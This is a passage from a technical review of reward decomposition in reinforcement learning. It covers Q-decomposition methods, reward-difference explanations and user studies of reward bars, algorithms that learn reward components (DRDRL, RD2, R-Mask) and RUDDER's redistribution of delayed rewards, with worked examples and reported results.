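Adding Q-values assumes that a point from one component is worth as much as a point from another. Simpkins and Isbell multiplied the rabbit's wolf rewards by 10, as might happen if two programmers wrote the components independently. The SARSA version of Q-decomposition then settled at a lower score on a fixed measure of food and survival. Multiplying one component by 10 changes the total reward and therefore the task, so the lower score is not an error in the method. However, someone has to choose the components' relative scales.

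Simpkins and Isbell's alternative, Arbi-Q, trains an arbitrator to choose which sub-agent to obey in each state, then takes that sub-agent's preferred action. Its score did not fall when they changed the reward scale. But the designer has to write an additional reward for the arbitrator, and must still weigh food against safety when doing so. Arbi-Q also cannot choose the compromise of going east in the earlier example, since neither sub-agent ranks it first.

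*Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition* covers the case where one component should take strict priority over another. It transforms the components so that their sum respects that order.

### What the designers supplied

A person chose the components in all of these experiments, and the software could identify which one each reward belonged to. In fruit collection, the designers knew the ten possible locations and, in the stronger versions, which inputs mattered to each head. Ms. Pac-Man required object positions, weights, a ghost penalty and a rule for rescaling. These results show what an agent can do with a good split, but they show little about how it would do with a poor one.

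The rewards were also fairly frequent. In fruit collection, an agent moving at random found fruit often enough to generate all the training data. In Ms. Pac-Man, there is a pellet every few steps. In the key-and-door task, by contrast, every failed episode would still earn zero after the reward for success was split, so HRA, SARSA and drQ would have nothing to learn from until the door first opened.

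The functions for reaching locations are a partial exception. In the strongest version of the fruit experiment, HRA learned how to reach each location whether or not a fruit was there, so it could learn from episodes in which that location gave no reward. Similarly, an agent could learn how to reach the key before it had ever opened the door. It would still need something to direct it there, and in Ms. Pac-Man the designers provided this by setting a weight for each kind of object.

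## Explaining an agent's choices by reward component

An agent's total Q-values show which action it prefers. With a separate Q-value for each reward component, a person can subtract one action's values from another's and see how much each component contributes to the preference. Juozapaitis and colleagues call the result a reward difference explanation. For actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ in state $s$, it has one entry for each component $c$:

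$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2)=Q_c(s,a_1)-Q_c(s,a_2)$$

A positive entry is a reason to prefer $a_1$, and a negative entry is a reason to prefer $a_2$. The entries add up to the difference between the total Q-values, so together they account for the whole preference.

### A robot at a junction

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short, crowded corridor or a long, empty one. Its reward has four components, and it has learned these values:

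| Component | Short corridor | Long corridor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 20 | 14 | +6 |
| Battery use | −3 | −7 | +4 |
| Collisions | −9 | −2 | −7 |
| Noise | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | +2 |

The robot takes the short corridor. The values are expected returns for the rest of the trip, so the −9 could represent a 9% chance of a collision with a reward of −100.

A list of four differences is easy to read, but some rewards have more than ten components. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the reasons needed to justify the choice. It has a positive part, MSX⁺, and a negative part, MSX⁻. The first step is to add up the disadvantages of the preferred action:

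$$d=\sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0}|\Delta_c| = 7+1 = 8$$

MSX⁺ is the smallest set of advantages whose sum exceeds $d$. A program can find it by adding advantages from largest to smallest until the sum exceeds $d$. Delivery contributes 6, which is not enough. Adding battery use brings the sum to 10, which is enough, so MSX⁺ contains delivery and battery use.

MSX⁻ shows why all of these advantages are necessary. Without the smallest one, the sum of MSX⁺ falls to

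$$v=\sum_{c\in \text{MSX}^+}\Delta_c-\min_{c\in \text{MSX}^+}\Delta_c = 10-4 = 6$$

MSX⁻ is the smallest set of disadvantages whose combined size exceeds $v$. Collisions, at 7, are enough on their own, so the explanation omits noise. The robot prefers the short corridor because it expects a better delivery and lower battery use, and the better delivery alone would not make up for the collisions. Without noise, the three remaining differences add up to 3 instead of 2, so the shorter explanation justifies the choice but overstates the margin.

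If one action is better on every component, it has no disadvantages to outweigh, and Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both sets empty. In some other cases, the explanation needs every component, so it is no shorter than the full list.

Small errors in the component values can change which reasons appear. Suppose the robot's estimates wrongly moved 2.5 points of the advantage from battery use to delivery. The differences would be 8.5 for delivery and 1.5 for battery use. Delivery alone would then outweigh the disadvantages, so battery use would disappear from the explanation. Watching the robot would not reveal the error, because its choice depends only on the totals, which would stay the same.

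### What the differences revealed in Lunar Lander

Juozapaitis and colleagues built an interface that shows these explanations as bar charts for any step of a recorded episode. For Lunar Lander, they split the term that guides the craft towards the pad into four parts: staying upright, touching the ground with the legs, getting closer to the pad and avoiding high speed.

The drQ and SARSA agents landed safely, but the guidance terms drove almost all their decisions. In one state near the pad, the researchers expected the crash penalty to matter most, but the minimal explanation for firing the main engine instead of doing nothing consisted mainly of speed and distance to the pad. A video of a safe landing would not show this, since a craft that follows the guidance terms can land just as well as one that responds to the landing bonus.

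Exact potential-based shaping would produce no bars in such a chart, because it affects every action equally and so cancels in the subtraction. The large bars therefore mean that either the guidance terms did not have this harmless form or the networks misestimated their values.

The interface also helped explain why the HRA agent crashed. Shortly before one crash, the agent chose to do nothing rather than fire an engine because it predicted smaller penalties for fuel, speed and tilting. Ending the episode early avoided further penalties. As in CliffWorld, HRA's component values did not describe the policy the agent followed, so they were poor predictions of what would happen next. The chart could still show which values had produced the choice.

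HRA learned large positive Q-values for some components that could only give penalties, whose true values cannot be above zero. A single total Q-value would have hidden this error. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced it to Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the networks' weights. Early in training, Adam could push an estimate slightly above zero, and later updates amplified the error because their targets included existing estimates.

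These case studies are by the method's developers. They show that the charts can expose faults, but they do not measure whether engineers find faults faster with the charts.

### Diagnosing faults during training

When actions are continuous, as in robot control, there may be no obvious second action to compare. MacGlashan and colleagues instead measure a component's influence, meaning how strongly it pushes the agent to adjust its current action $\bar a$. If every component has a weight of 1 and $Q_{\neg i}$ is the total without component $i$, the influence is

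$$I_i(s)=\lVert\nabla_a Q(s,\bar a)-\nabla_a Q_{\neg i}(s,\bar a)\rVert=\lVert\nabla_a Q_i(s,\bar a)\rVert$$

A component can have a large value but almost no influence on the agent's choice if the agent would receive about the same amount whichever action it took. A component's share is its influence divided by the sum of all the components' influences.

In one episode with a two-legged walking robot, forward progress had a larger share than the falling penalty except at two points, first when the robot was about to fall into a pit and then when it could no longer move forward and stood still to avoid falling. In Lunar Lander, the terms for position, angle and speed kept a large share throughout training, averaged over ten runs. MacGlashan and colleagues suspected that the agent relied too heavily on these terms, which agrees with the earlier case study, although that study used a different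 algorithm and measure.

They demonstrate three diagnoses:

- **Missing information.** The Lunar Lander agent's estimate of the landing bonus went flat near the end of the episode and stopped matching the actual return. The simulator waits many steps after touchdown before it gives the bonus, and the agent's observations do not change during the wait. Adding the time since the craft stopped moving made the estimate much more accurate.
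- **Impossible values.** The estimate for the crash penalty sometimes rose above zero. Forcing it to stay negative made it easier to interpret but did not change how well the agent learned to land.
- **A penalty that discouraged exploration.** Early in training, the walking robot's falling penalty had a larger share than forward progress. This was the evidence for introducing the penalty gradually.

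Engineers can get these diagnostics without a general loss of performance, because the corrected algorithm performs at least as well as the original overall, although its scores varied more. But the agents eventually learned good policies in both environments without the three remedies, so the examples do not show that diagnosis was necessary for success.

All these tools need a reward with explicit terms. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to extract them. The model receives the reward function's code and a description of the system, then writes a new function that returns each component separately, with a short name for each. The test system was a simulation of four connected water tanks. Its reward already had three clear terms, one for the water-level error in each of two tanks and one for abrupt changes to the pumps.

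Kim and colleagues give no error rate for the rewriting step. Their accuracy figures are for other steps, such as choosing the right type of explanation for a question, where the best model averaged 97.5% on 90 test questions. A program could easily check that the rewritten components add up to the original reward, but not that their names are accurate.

### What people learn from reward bars

Developers can use these charts to find faults, but other people may not understand them. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that researchers should test what people can do with an explanation, because ratings of confidence or understanding record only opinions.

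Anderson and colleagues ran such a test with 124 people who had no training in AI. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to choose an object to attack. One group saw only the game. A second also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect a Q-value. A third saw reward bars for six components, such as damage to enemy forts, and a fourth saw both the maps and the bars. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's choice, then saw the choice and any explanation provided to their group. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their answers.

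People who saw both explanations gave better descriptions than those who saw only the game (F(1,59) = 8.37, p = 0.005), a difference that accounted for about 12% of the variance in those two groups' scores. Neither explanation alone significantly improved the descriptions. When the researchers pooled the groups, people with reward bars scored higher than people without them (F(1,122) = 6.45, p = 0.012), which accounted for about 5% of the variance. The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

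Better descriptions did not lead to consistently better predictions. No group improved over the 14 decisions, and the most useful explanation varied by decision. On three decisions, the group with both explanations had the lowest accuracy and the group with neither had the highest. People with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. On one decision, everyone in the bars-only group predicted wrongly, apparently because they overlooked how much the agent's own health mattered.

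Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked the narrower question of which of two reward components an agent prioritises, if either. Their agents drove on a simulated highway or played Ms. Pac-Man, and they differed in their rewards for behaviours such as changing lanes or eating ghosts. After exclusions, 127 people took part in the highway study and 159 in the Ms. Pac-Man study. Each study had four groups. Two saw a policy summary, a selection of moments when the agent's choice of action mattered most, and two saw randomly selected moments. One group in each pair also saw reward bars.

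Reward bars increased the share of correct answers in both studies, with p-values between 0.014 and 0.018 for the highway and below 0.001 for Ms. Pac-Man. Among people who saw no bars, the policy summary helped only in Ms. Pac-Man (p = 0.002). Adding the summary to the bars did not significantly improve results overall in either study. For a highway agent that received a reward of 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, the share of correct answers was 0.55 with the summary and bars, 0.44 with random moments and bars, 0.26 with the summary alone and 0.18 with random moments alone. The confidence intervals for the two conditions with bars overlap.

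Septon and colleagues acknowledge that this task may have suited reward bars well. Participants could often answer by finding the tallest bar. In Ms. Pac-Man, they also used the agents' Q-values and actions to decide what the agents preferred, so the bars showed part of the evidence used to determine the correct answers. Participants with bars saw still images while the others saw videos, which makes the effect of the bars harder to isolate.

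In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) used the highway environment again to test a different aid. They made videos comparing what happened after the agent's chosen action with what would have happened after its second choice. In the first study, each of 115 people saw one type of explanation. In the second, each of 49 people saw every type in the table below except the summary alone. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

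| Explanation | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Policy summary alone | 0.31 | not tested |
| Outcome videos | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Videos and bars | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The combination was significantly better than either videos or bars in both studies (p < 0.001), while videos and bars did not differ significantly from each other. However, people with bars alone saw the component values of only the chosen action, while people with the combination also saw those of the alternative. Some of the improvement may therefore come from comparing two sets of values, as a reward difference explanation does, and not from the videos. Confidence did not differ significantly between the types of explanation, and 26 of the 49 people in the second study ranked the combination last.

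In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested a forecast of rewards over time without named components. They asked 100 people to identify which of four goals a Ms. Pac-Man agent was pursuing. Given a chart and description of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps, participants were right 34.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The goal of losing a life was the easiest to identify, at 50.5%, because it was the only one with negative rewards. Accuracy on the other three averaged about 30%. Videos of the agent in similar situations raised overall accuracy to 53%. The forecast did not separate dots from ghosts, so this result is not evidence against component bars, but it suggests that knowing when rewards will arrive is of little use without knowing what they are for.

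People who understand agents' strategies may still not know which agent to use. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) used altered game images to show what would have changed an agent's action. The images helped people identify agents' strategies but not choose the right agent for a particular task. People can also find it difficult to choose a reward. In a user study in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), 55% of participants who saw only the reward functions did no better than random at picking ones that would improve the policy.

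### From the bars to the agent

The studies by Anderson and colleagues and by Septon and colleagues both used component values with known distortions. Anderson and colleagues trained their agent with SARSA, so its values included losses from random moves during training. The bars showed large expected losses from attacking friendly forts, even for many actions that attacked enemies. After training, the agent appeared to attack its own side only when it had no other option. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent's estimates were too pessimistic. This discovery is useful to an engineer, but someone who took the bars as a forecast would expect losses that the finished agent was unlikely to suffer.

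Septon and colleagues computed their reward bars with HRA, which values each component as if that component alone will control the agent's later actions. Participants could therefore rank an agent's priorities correctly from bars that forecast its rewards inaccurately, so their accuracy on the ranking task is not evidence that the component values were correct.

Even accurate component values hold for only one policy. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) estimates the future value of separate tactical features from recorded play. An analyst can change the features' weights and see how a player's possible actions are re-ranked. The new ranking is still based on play continuing as it did in the recordings, so it does not show what would happen if the whole team adopted the new priorities.

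A reward difference also explains only one choice in one state, but people often want to understand something an agent does repeatedly. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) define a behaviour as a pattern of actions across many episodes and measure it with a function that assigns a number to each policy. For the highway agents, that number could be the average number of lane changes per episode. They propose ways to adapt three existing methods to explain such patterns but do not implement the adaptations.

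The bars also don't show why a component was included in the reward. One of Septon and colleagues' highway agents received 8 for changing lanes, 5 for keeping to the right-hand lane and 1 for speeding up. A participant who ranked these correctly might predict that the car would often change lanes, without knowing why anyone would want it to. The researchers had chosen these numbers to make the agents behave differently. In a real car, a designer might reward lane changes to encourage overtaking, and constant weaving on an empty road would then be a fault. The bars would look the same if the designer wanted lane changes for their own sake, perhaps to test the steering, but the weaving would then be a success.

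## Finding components in an undivided reward

The driving agents' reward bars had names because researchers wrote each term of the reward. Kim and colleagues start from the reward's source code, while Terzolo and colleagues start from a fixed list of subtasks. When neither exists, an algorithm has to infer the components from the states, the actions and the total reward.

Many splits add up to the correct total reward, so the algorithm also needs a criterion that rejects useless ones, especially splits that divide the reward into equal halves or leave one component empty.

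### Rewards that an agent can collect separately

Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, treat components as resources. An agent that pursues one resource should collect a lot of it and little of the others. Let $\pi_i$ be the best policy for component $i$ alone, and let $U_i^{\pi_j}(s)$ be the return in component $i$ when the agent starts in state $s$ and follows the policy for component $j$. The criterion has two terms:

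$$J_{\text{nontrivial}}=\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_i U_i^{\pi_i}(s)\Big],\qquad J_{\text{independent}}=\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_{i\neq j}U_i^{\pi_j}(s)\Big]$$

The algorithm maximizes the first term minus the second. Suppose a small grid has wood in one corner and water in another, and reaching either gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Without discounting, four possible splits of this reward score as follows.

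| Split | $J_{\text{nontrivial}}$ | $J_{\text{independent}}$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood in one component, water in the other | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 80% of wood and 20% of water in one, the rest in the other | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Half of each reward in both | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Everything in one, the other empty | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The last row has a range because an empty component gives its policy no goal. That policy may reach the wood or water by accident, or never reach either.

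A neural network takes the state as input and assigns each component a fraction of the reward. The fractions add up to 1, so the components always sum to the correct total. However, this also makes every component zero when the total is zero. That rules out invented components that cancel each other, but also real ones, such as a prize of 2 and a penalty of 2 at the same step.

The algorithm estimates the two terms by running every component's policy for ten steps from the same starting states and scoring each run on every component. This requires resetting the environment to chosen states, which is possible in many simulators but rarely on a physical robot.

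Grimm and Singh first tested the method on a 5 × 5 grid with a reward in each corner. With two components, the network divided the rewards between two halves of the grid, and with four, it gave each corner its own component. Some runs failed, though. In one, all four corners ended up in a single component, and in another, three did. If a component becomes empty before its policy has learned to collect anything, it can get stuck there. The researchers made this less common by giving more weight to components with low returns. With $U_i$ short for $U_i^{\pi_i}(s)$, the weight on each part of the first term is

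$$\alpha_i=10\cdot\frac{e^{-2U_i}}{\sum_k e^{-2U_k}}$$

They also ran each experiment four times and kept the split with the best score.

On the Atari games Pacman, Seaquest and Assault, the network assigned nearly all of each reward to one component. With two components in Pacman, the larger share averaged more than 99%. This figure measures how sharply the network divided the reward, but not whether the division was meaningful. To check that, Grimm and Singh plotted where on the screen each component gave reward. The components mostly covered different regions, so it would be more natural to name them after places than after events such as shooting a shark.

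The components were somewhat useful for training. A new agent that could only choose among the components' policies learned Seaquest and Assault faster than a standard DQN agent, but reached a lower final score. When the researchers restricted rewards to part of the screen, it learned faster and its final score was competitive. None of these rewards was very sparse, since a random player collected enough of them for the researchers to draw their plots.

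### Splitting the distribution of returns

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*, removed the need for resets. Their method, DRDRL, learns from ordinary play. It extends Rainbow, an Atari agent that predicts how likely each possible return is, where DQN predicts only the average. DRDRL predicts a separate distribution for each component's return $Z_i$ and combines them by convolution, which adds up the probabilities of all the ways to reach a given total:

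$$P(Z_1+Z_2=v)\approx\sum_k P(Z_1=k)\,P(Z_2=v-k)$$

If one component returns 0 or 1 with equal probability and the other returns 0 or 2, the total is 0, 1, 2 or 3, each with probability 1/4.

The formula assumes that the components vary independently, but they don't when earning one reward rules out another. Suppose the agent in the room with a red and a blue door is equally likely to open either one. The total return is always 1, but convolving the true component distributions gives a 1/4 chance of 0 and a 1/4 chance of 2. The network can predict the total correctly only if it makes both components constant, and then neither matches the return from a door. The researchers built a version without the independence assumption, but it performed worse.

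Convolution alone would allow an empty component, so DRDRL adds a second objective. For each pair of components, it finds each component's best action and predicts the distribution of the total return after that action. Training favours components for which these distributions differ.

These objectives leave the components partly undetermined. One can add a function of the state to one component's returns and subtract it from the other's without changing the total or either component's best action. But this changes the component rewards, which the researchers calculate afterwards as $R_i=Z_i-\gamma Z_i'$, where $Z_i'$ is the component's return from the next step on. A component can therefore show a reward at a step where the agent earned nothing. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) suggested examining moments when a component's reward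 jumps but the total does not.

DRDRL outperformed Rainbow on six Atari games, averaged over three runs. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that shoots sharks, rescues divers and has to surface for oxygen. When DRDRL split the reward into two components, one supplied most of the reward when the submarine was near the surface with rescued divers, and the other when it shot sharks. An agent that followed only the first component stayed near the surface, and an agent that followed only the second attacked aggressively and soon ran out of oxygen. The researchers based these descriptions on their own reading of plots and videos. "Rescuing divers" and "being near the surface" describe the first component about equally well, because the two occur together in the game.

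DRDRL also beat Rainbow on StarGunner, a shooting game with only one source of reward. One component focused on the upper part of the screen and the other on the lower part. The same reviewer asked why the method helps even when its main assumption seems to be false. A higher score is therefore weak evidence that the components match separate sources of reward. Another reviewer noted that the experiments used only two or three components and included no other decomposition method. The meta-reviewer asked how the researchers had chosen the six games (NeurIPS, 2019).

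### Few features, and different ones

A year later, *RD2*, by the same six researchers (Lin, Yang and colleagues), based the split on features of the state, so the split no longer depended on any policy. Its definitions assume a factored decision process, in which the state is a list of separate features and each reward component depends on a subset $s_i$ of them.

For each component, $s_i$ is the smallest set of features that predicts the component as well as the full state does. RD2 measures the size of a set by its entropy $H(s_i)$, the average number of bits needed to record the features' values. The best split has the lowest total entropy among those where no component's features are a subset of another's.

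In their example, an agent on a grid earns 2 for reaching a treasure and −2 for colliding with a monster. On a 4 × 4 grid, each position takes 4 bits to encode if all squares are equally likely and the positions are independent.

| Components | Features needed | Total bits | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure / monster | agent, treasure / agent, monster | 8 + 8 = 16 | yes |
| Half / half | all / all | 12 + 12 = 24 | no |
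| Everything / nothing | all / none | 12 + 0 = 12 | no |
| Monster and half of treasure / half of treasure | all / agent, treasure | 12 + 8 = 20 | no |

Low entropy alone would select the split with an empty component, at 12 bits. The subset condition excludes it.

The definition still allows some arbitrary splits. Both components in the first row depend on the agent's position, so any function of that position can move from one to the other, as with overlapping terms in a utility function.

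In a game played from images, there is no ready list of features and entropy is slow to estimate. RD2 therefore computes a map of features from the image and gives each component a mask, whose value $m_{i,l}$ between 0 and 1 controls how much of feature $l$ reaches component $i$. With $\hat s_i$ for the masked features and $g_i$ for the network that predicts component $i$ from them, training minimizes

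$$w_1\Big(r-\sum_i g_i(\hat s_i,a)\Big)^2+w_2\sum_i\log\sum_l m_{i,l}-w_3\sum_{i\neq j}\log\sum_l\max(m_{i,l}-m_{j,l},\,0)$$

The first term of RD2's loss makes the components add up to the reward, the second keeps the masks small, and the third makes the components differ. An alternative third term trains another network to predict one component from the other's features and favours splits where the prediction fails. Without the third term, RD2 splits the reward into equal halves.

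Small mask values are an imperfect proxy for low entropy. A mask value of 0.1 shrinks a feature without removing its information, since later layers can multiply the feature by ten. In the treasure task, both components needed the agent's position, but one mask gave it much larger values than the other. The size of a mask value is therefore a poor measure of a feature's importance.

RD2 separated the two rewards in the treasure task, where it received the objects' coordinates directly. When the agent reached the treasure and hit the monster in the same step, the total reward was 0, and RD2 predicted 1.92 for the treasure and −1.84 for the monster. Grimm and Singh's shares could not represent this case.

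The Atari results were less exact. In UpNDown, the agent earns 3 for hitting a flag and 2 for jumping on another car. The flag component predicted 2.85 and 2.78 in two examples of hitting a flag, and the car component predicted 1.98 and 1.68 in two examples of jumping on a car. In Gopher, the agent earns 0.8 for catching a gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole. When it caught the gopher, about a quarter of the predicted reward came from the hole component. Saliency maps showed that the components responded to the expected objects, though again the researchers chose and interpreted the examples.

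Averaged over three runs, RD2 learned more slowly than Rainbow and DRDRL at first, because its early component rewards were noisy, but later overtook both. Lin and colleagues suggest that each component's value became easier to learn because it depended on only part of the state. But the masks select features that predict the reward at the current step, and a component's value can also depend on features that matter only for later rewards. In the key-and-door task, the key's location doesn't affect the reward for opening the door, but an agent without the key must know that location to estimate its return.

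### Looking for causes in the state

In *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Fryen and colleagues (2024) wanted to show which parts of the state cause each reward. A component's Q-value can also depend on parts that don't. In Gopher, for example, a saliency map for the hole component's Q-value highlighted the scoreboard, which changes as a result of the reward.

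Their method for an undivided reward, R-Mask, has four objectives. The masked features must predict rewards that add up to the total. Each mask should retain little information about the state, and different masks should share little information. The fourth objective deals with distractions such as the scoreboard. The researchers disturb parts of the image they know to be irrelevant and train the network to produce the same features as before. A second method, Q-Mask, receives the true component rewards, so comparing the two gives some idea of what is lost when an algorithm receives only the total.

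Lu and colleagues ran both methods on the treasure task, where the correct masks are known. They scored each mask by its distance from the correct one and counted scores below 1 as effective. Q-Mask averaged 0.507 and R-Mask 1.913, so R-Mask, which received only the total reward, did not reliably find the right features. R-Mask uses RD2's approximations but adds other objectives, so this is not an exact replication. Still, it suggests that RD2's clean result depends on the details of training.

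R-Mask can predict the total reward well even when its predictions of the components are inaccurate. In one state, moving right reached the treasure and moving left hit the monster.

| Move | Treasure component | Monster component | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2.29 | −0.29 | 2.00 |
| Left | 0.29 | −2.19 | −1.90 |
| Up | 0.31 | −0.30 | 0.02 |

The treasure component is about 0.3 too high for every move, and the monster component is too low by a similar amount. Subtracting one move's values from another's would remove most of this error, but a chart of a single move's components would show a penalty for a monster that the agent avoids.

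In one Gopher state, R-Mask predicted reward components of 0.83 and 0.20, where the true values were 0.8 and 0.15. Ms. Pac-Man was harder, and R-Mask's masks for ghosts and energy pills often looked alike. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the link between the two rewards, since the player can eat a ghost only after eating an energy pill. Predictions were also fairly inaccurate for dots, which are worth 0.25 each compared with 5 for a ghost.

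The more accurate masks did not produce a better agent. In the treasure task, Q-Mask earned an average return of 1.97 and R-Mask earned 2. Q-Mask's agent sees only the masked features, so an early mistake in a mask can hide a feature the agent needs.

### How to judge a learned split

None of the four studies tested whether other people could understand the components. Lu and colleagues say some of their conclusions rest on their own subjective assessment, and they leave a user study for later work. On the Atari games, researchers in all four studies worked out what the components meant only after training the networks, so someone who expects to find components for sharks and divers may mistake one that tracks depth for one of these.

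The choice of games can also make a split look more impressive than it is. A program could separate the rewards in UpNDown and Gopher by size alone, because 3 always means a flag and 0.15 always means a hole. The treasure task includes a better test, in which opposite rewards cancel, so the total is the same as when nothing happens. A game with two events worth the same amount would be another good test.

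If the true components are known, researchers can hide them during training and then compare them with the learned ones, allowing for swapped labels and constant shifts. They should report failed runs too, since a method that finds the right split one time in four is of little use when nobody knows which run to trust. They can also change one feature, such as by moving only the monster, to see whether only the component named for that feature changes. Fidelity, Lu and colleagues' measure of how often the agent makes the same choice with masked features as with the full state, can't replace these tests because a mask that hides nothing scores 100%.

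### A single reward for success

All these experiments used games with several rewarding events. Now suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 when it stands at the door with the key, and 0 otherwise.

Under Grimm and Singh's criterion, any split that gives part of this reward to each component sends both policies to the door, so both terms equal 1 and their difference is 0. A split that leaves one component empty scores higher, because that component's policy can stay away from the door and the difference can then reach 1. With the weights that the researchers added in practice, equal halves score 4 and the split with an empty component scores at most 1.2. The criterion therefore selects a useless split with or without these weights.

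DRDRL's independence assumption has a similar effect. Without discounting, the return is either 0 or 1. The sum of two independent quantities that both vary takes at least three values, so two components can fit the return exactly only if one of them is constant. The other is then the original reward, apart from a constant.

RD2's definition does not allow a reward that requires both the key and a particular agent position to be split into two components, provided that every combination of features can occur. Each component would have to depend on a feature that the other does not. That feature would also affect the total, because the other component could not cancel its effect. One component would therefore have to be independent of the key and the other of the agent's position, and no sum of two such components can reproduce a reward that requires both.

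The trained networks only approximate these criteria, so they would still output two components. On StarGunner, the components divided the screen into top and bottom. These methods also cannot help an agent reach the door for the first time.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that factors are hard to interpret when the reward has only one aspect. They suggest also training the network to predict how the environment changes. This would add information that the reward lacks, since picking up the key changes the state whether or not the agent later opens the door.

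*GORDON* (2026) learns a reward for long robot tasks from demonstrations, without subtask labels. The learned reward rises in stages, and the boundaries between them largely match the points where the simulator records the end of a subtask. The stages divide the task over time, but a person still has to name them.

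## Spreading a delayed reward over earlier steps

A reward for opening a door may have no separate features, but an algorithm can still move parts of it to earlier steps. This reward redistribution gives the agent feedback sooner without changing the return. The simplest methods produce one unlabelled number per step. Later methods also try to show which part of the scene or aspect of behaviour each number depends on.

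### Return equivalence

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, call two tasks return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. The two tasks therefore have the same ranking of policies and the same optimal policy. Redistribution meets a stricter condition because it preserves the return of every episode, not just the expected return.

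The argument assumes no discounting, which would favour policies that collect their redistributed rewards early.

Return equivalence also allows useless redistributions. Giving 0.1 to each of the ten steps in a successful key-and-door episode preserves the return, but it rewards a step on a detour as much as the step that picks up the key.

### Paying for changes in the predicted return

Arjona-Medina and colleagues define a redistribution as optimal if the agent never has any further reward to expect. Each action then brings its full expected benefit or cost at once. They prove that this happens exactly when the average payment for a step equals the change in the original task's Q-value:

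$$\mathbb{E}\big[r'_t \mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1},s_t,a_t\big]=Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)-Q^{\pi}(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

The agent can then compare the actions available in a state just by averaging the immediate rewards that follow each one. Methods that pass values back one step at a time can need exponentially more updates as the delay grows.

The algorithm, RUDDER, estimates these changes with an LSTM (Long Short-Term Memory), a neural network that processes a sequence and stores information from earlier steps. The network trains on completed episodes and learns to predict the final return $G$ from the states and actions so far. If $g_t$ is its prediction after step $t$ and $g_0=0$, the redistributed reward is

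$$r'_t=g_t-g_{t-1},\qquad\text{with a final correction of } G-g_T$$

The predictions cancel in the sum, so the total is exactly $G$ even if the network is inaccurate.

Suppose a partly trained agent picks up the key in a third of its episodes and opens the door in 60% of those. An accurate prediction is 0.2 at the start and 0.6 once the agent has the key. If nothing else changes the prediction until the door opens or time runs out, RUDDER assigns the following rewards.

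| Event | Key and door | Key only | No key |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Picks up the key | 0.4 | 0.4 | – |
| Opens the door | 0.4 | – | – |
| Time runs out | – | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The agent gets 0.4 for the key before it reaches the door, but gains nothing overall if it stops after getting the key. Potential-based shaping with the predicted return as its potential would give the same rewards, except for the constant 0.2 at the start. RUDDER learns this prediction and updates it as the policy changes.

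The redistributed reward of 0.4 depends as much on the agent's current behavior as on the key. Once the agent picks up the key and opens the door in every episode, the network predicts 1 from the start, so picking up the key receives a redistributed reward of 0. The key is still necessary, but picking it up no longer changes the prediction. Someone who treated these rewards as measures of each step's importance would wrongly conclude that the key had stopped mattering.

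Prediction errors can also create false rewards. If the prediction wavers between 0.55 and 0.65 while the agent carries the key, the agent receives small rewards and penalties for no reason. Arjona-Medina and colleagues chose an LSTM partly because its prediction tends to stay constant until something important happens. They also gave the network the differences between consecutive steps, to stop it from relying on late states that already summarise what happened earlier. If it relied on those states, the steps that caused the success would get no credit.

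The researchers tested RUDDER on small tasks designed to be hard for other methods. In one, the agent makes 20 moves on a grid and only the first two affect the return. Going up and then right gives a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end, while any other opening gives 50 immediately and nothing later. RUDDER learned the better opening significantly faster than versions of Q-learning, SARSA and potential-based shaping (p < 10⁻¹⁷, over 100 trials).

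Results on 52 Atari games were less clear. The researchers added RUDDER to PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, and averaged three runs per game. PPO learned faster with RUDDER on 32 games and without it on 20. Its final score was higher with RUDDER on 29 games and without it on 23, a split that could easily arise by chance. The improvement was considerable on four games that the researchers selected for their delayed rewards, including Bowling, where RUDDER moved the reward to the actions that steered the ball. The researchers caution that training the LSTM takes extra time, that it works poorly on very long sequences, and that the method may not help when rewards are not delayed.

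### Fitting a reward to each step

Another approach, which Jia and colleagues also study, is to fit a fixed reward $\hat r(s,a)$ whose sum over each episode matches the return. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, treat each episode as one linear equation. Let $d_k$ list how many times episode $k$ visited each state–action pair, and let $r$ list the unknown rewards. The episode's return $G_k$ is then $d_k^{\top}r$ plus noise, and least squares gives the estimate

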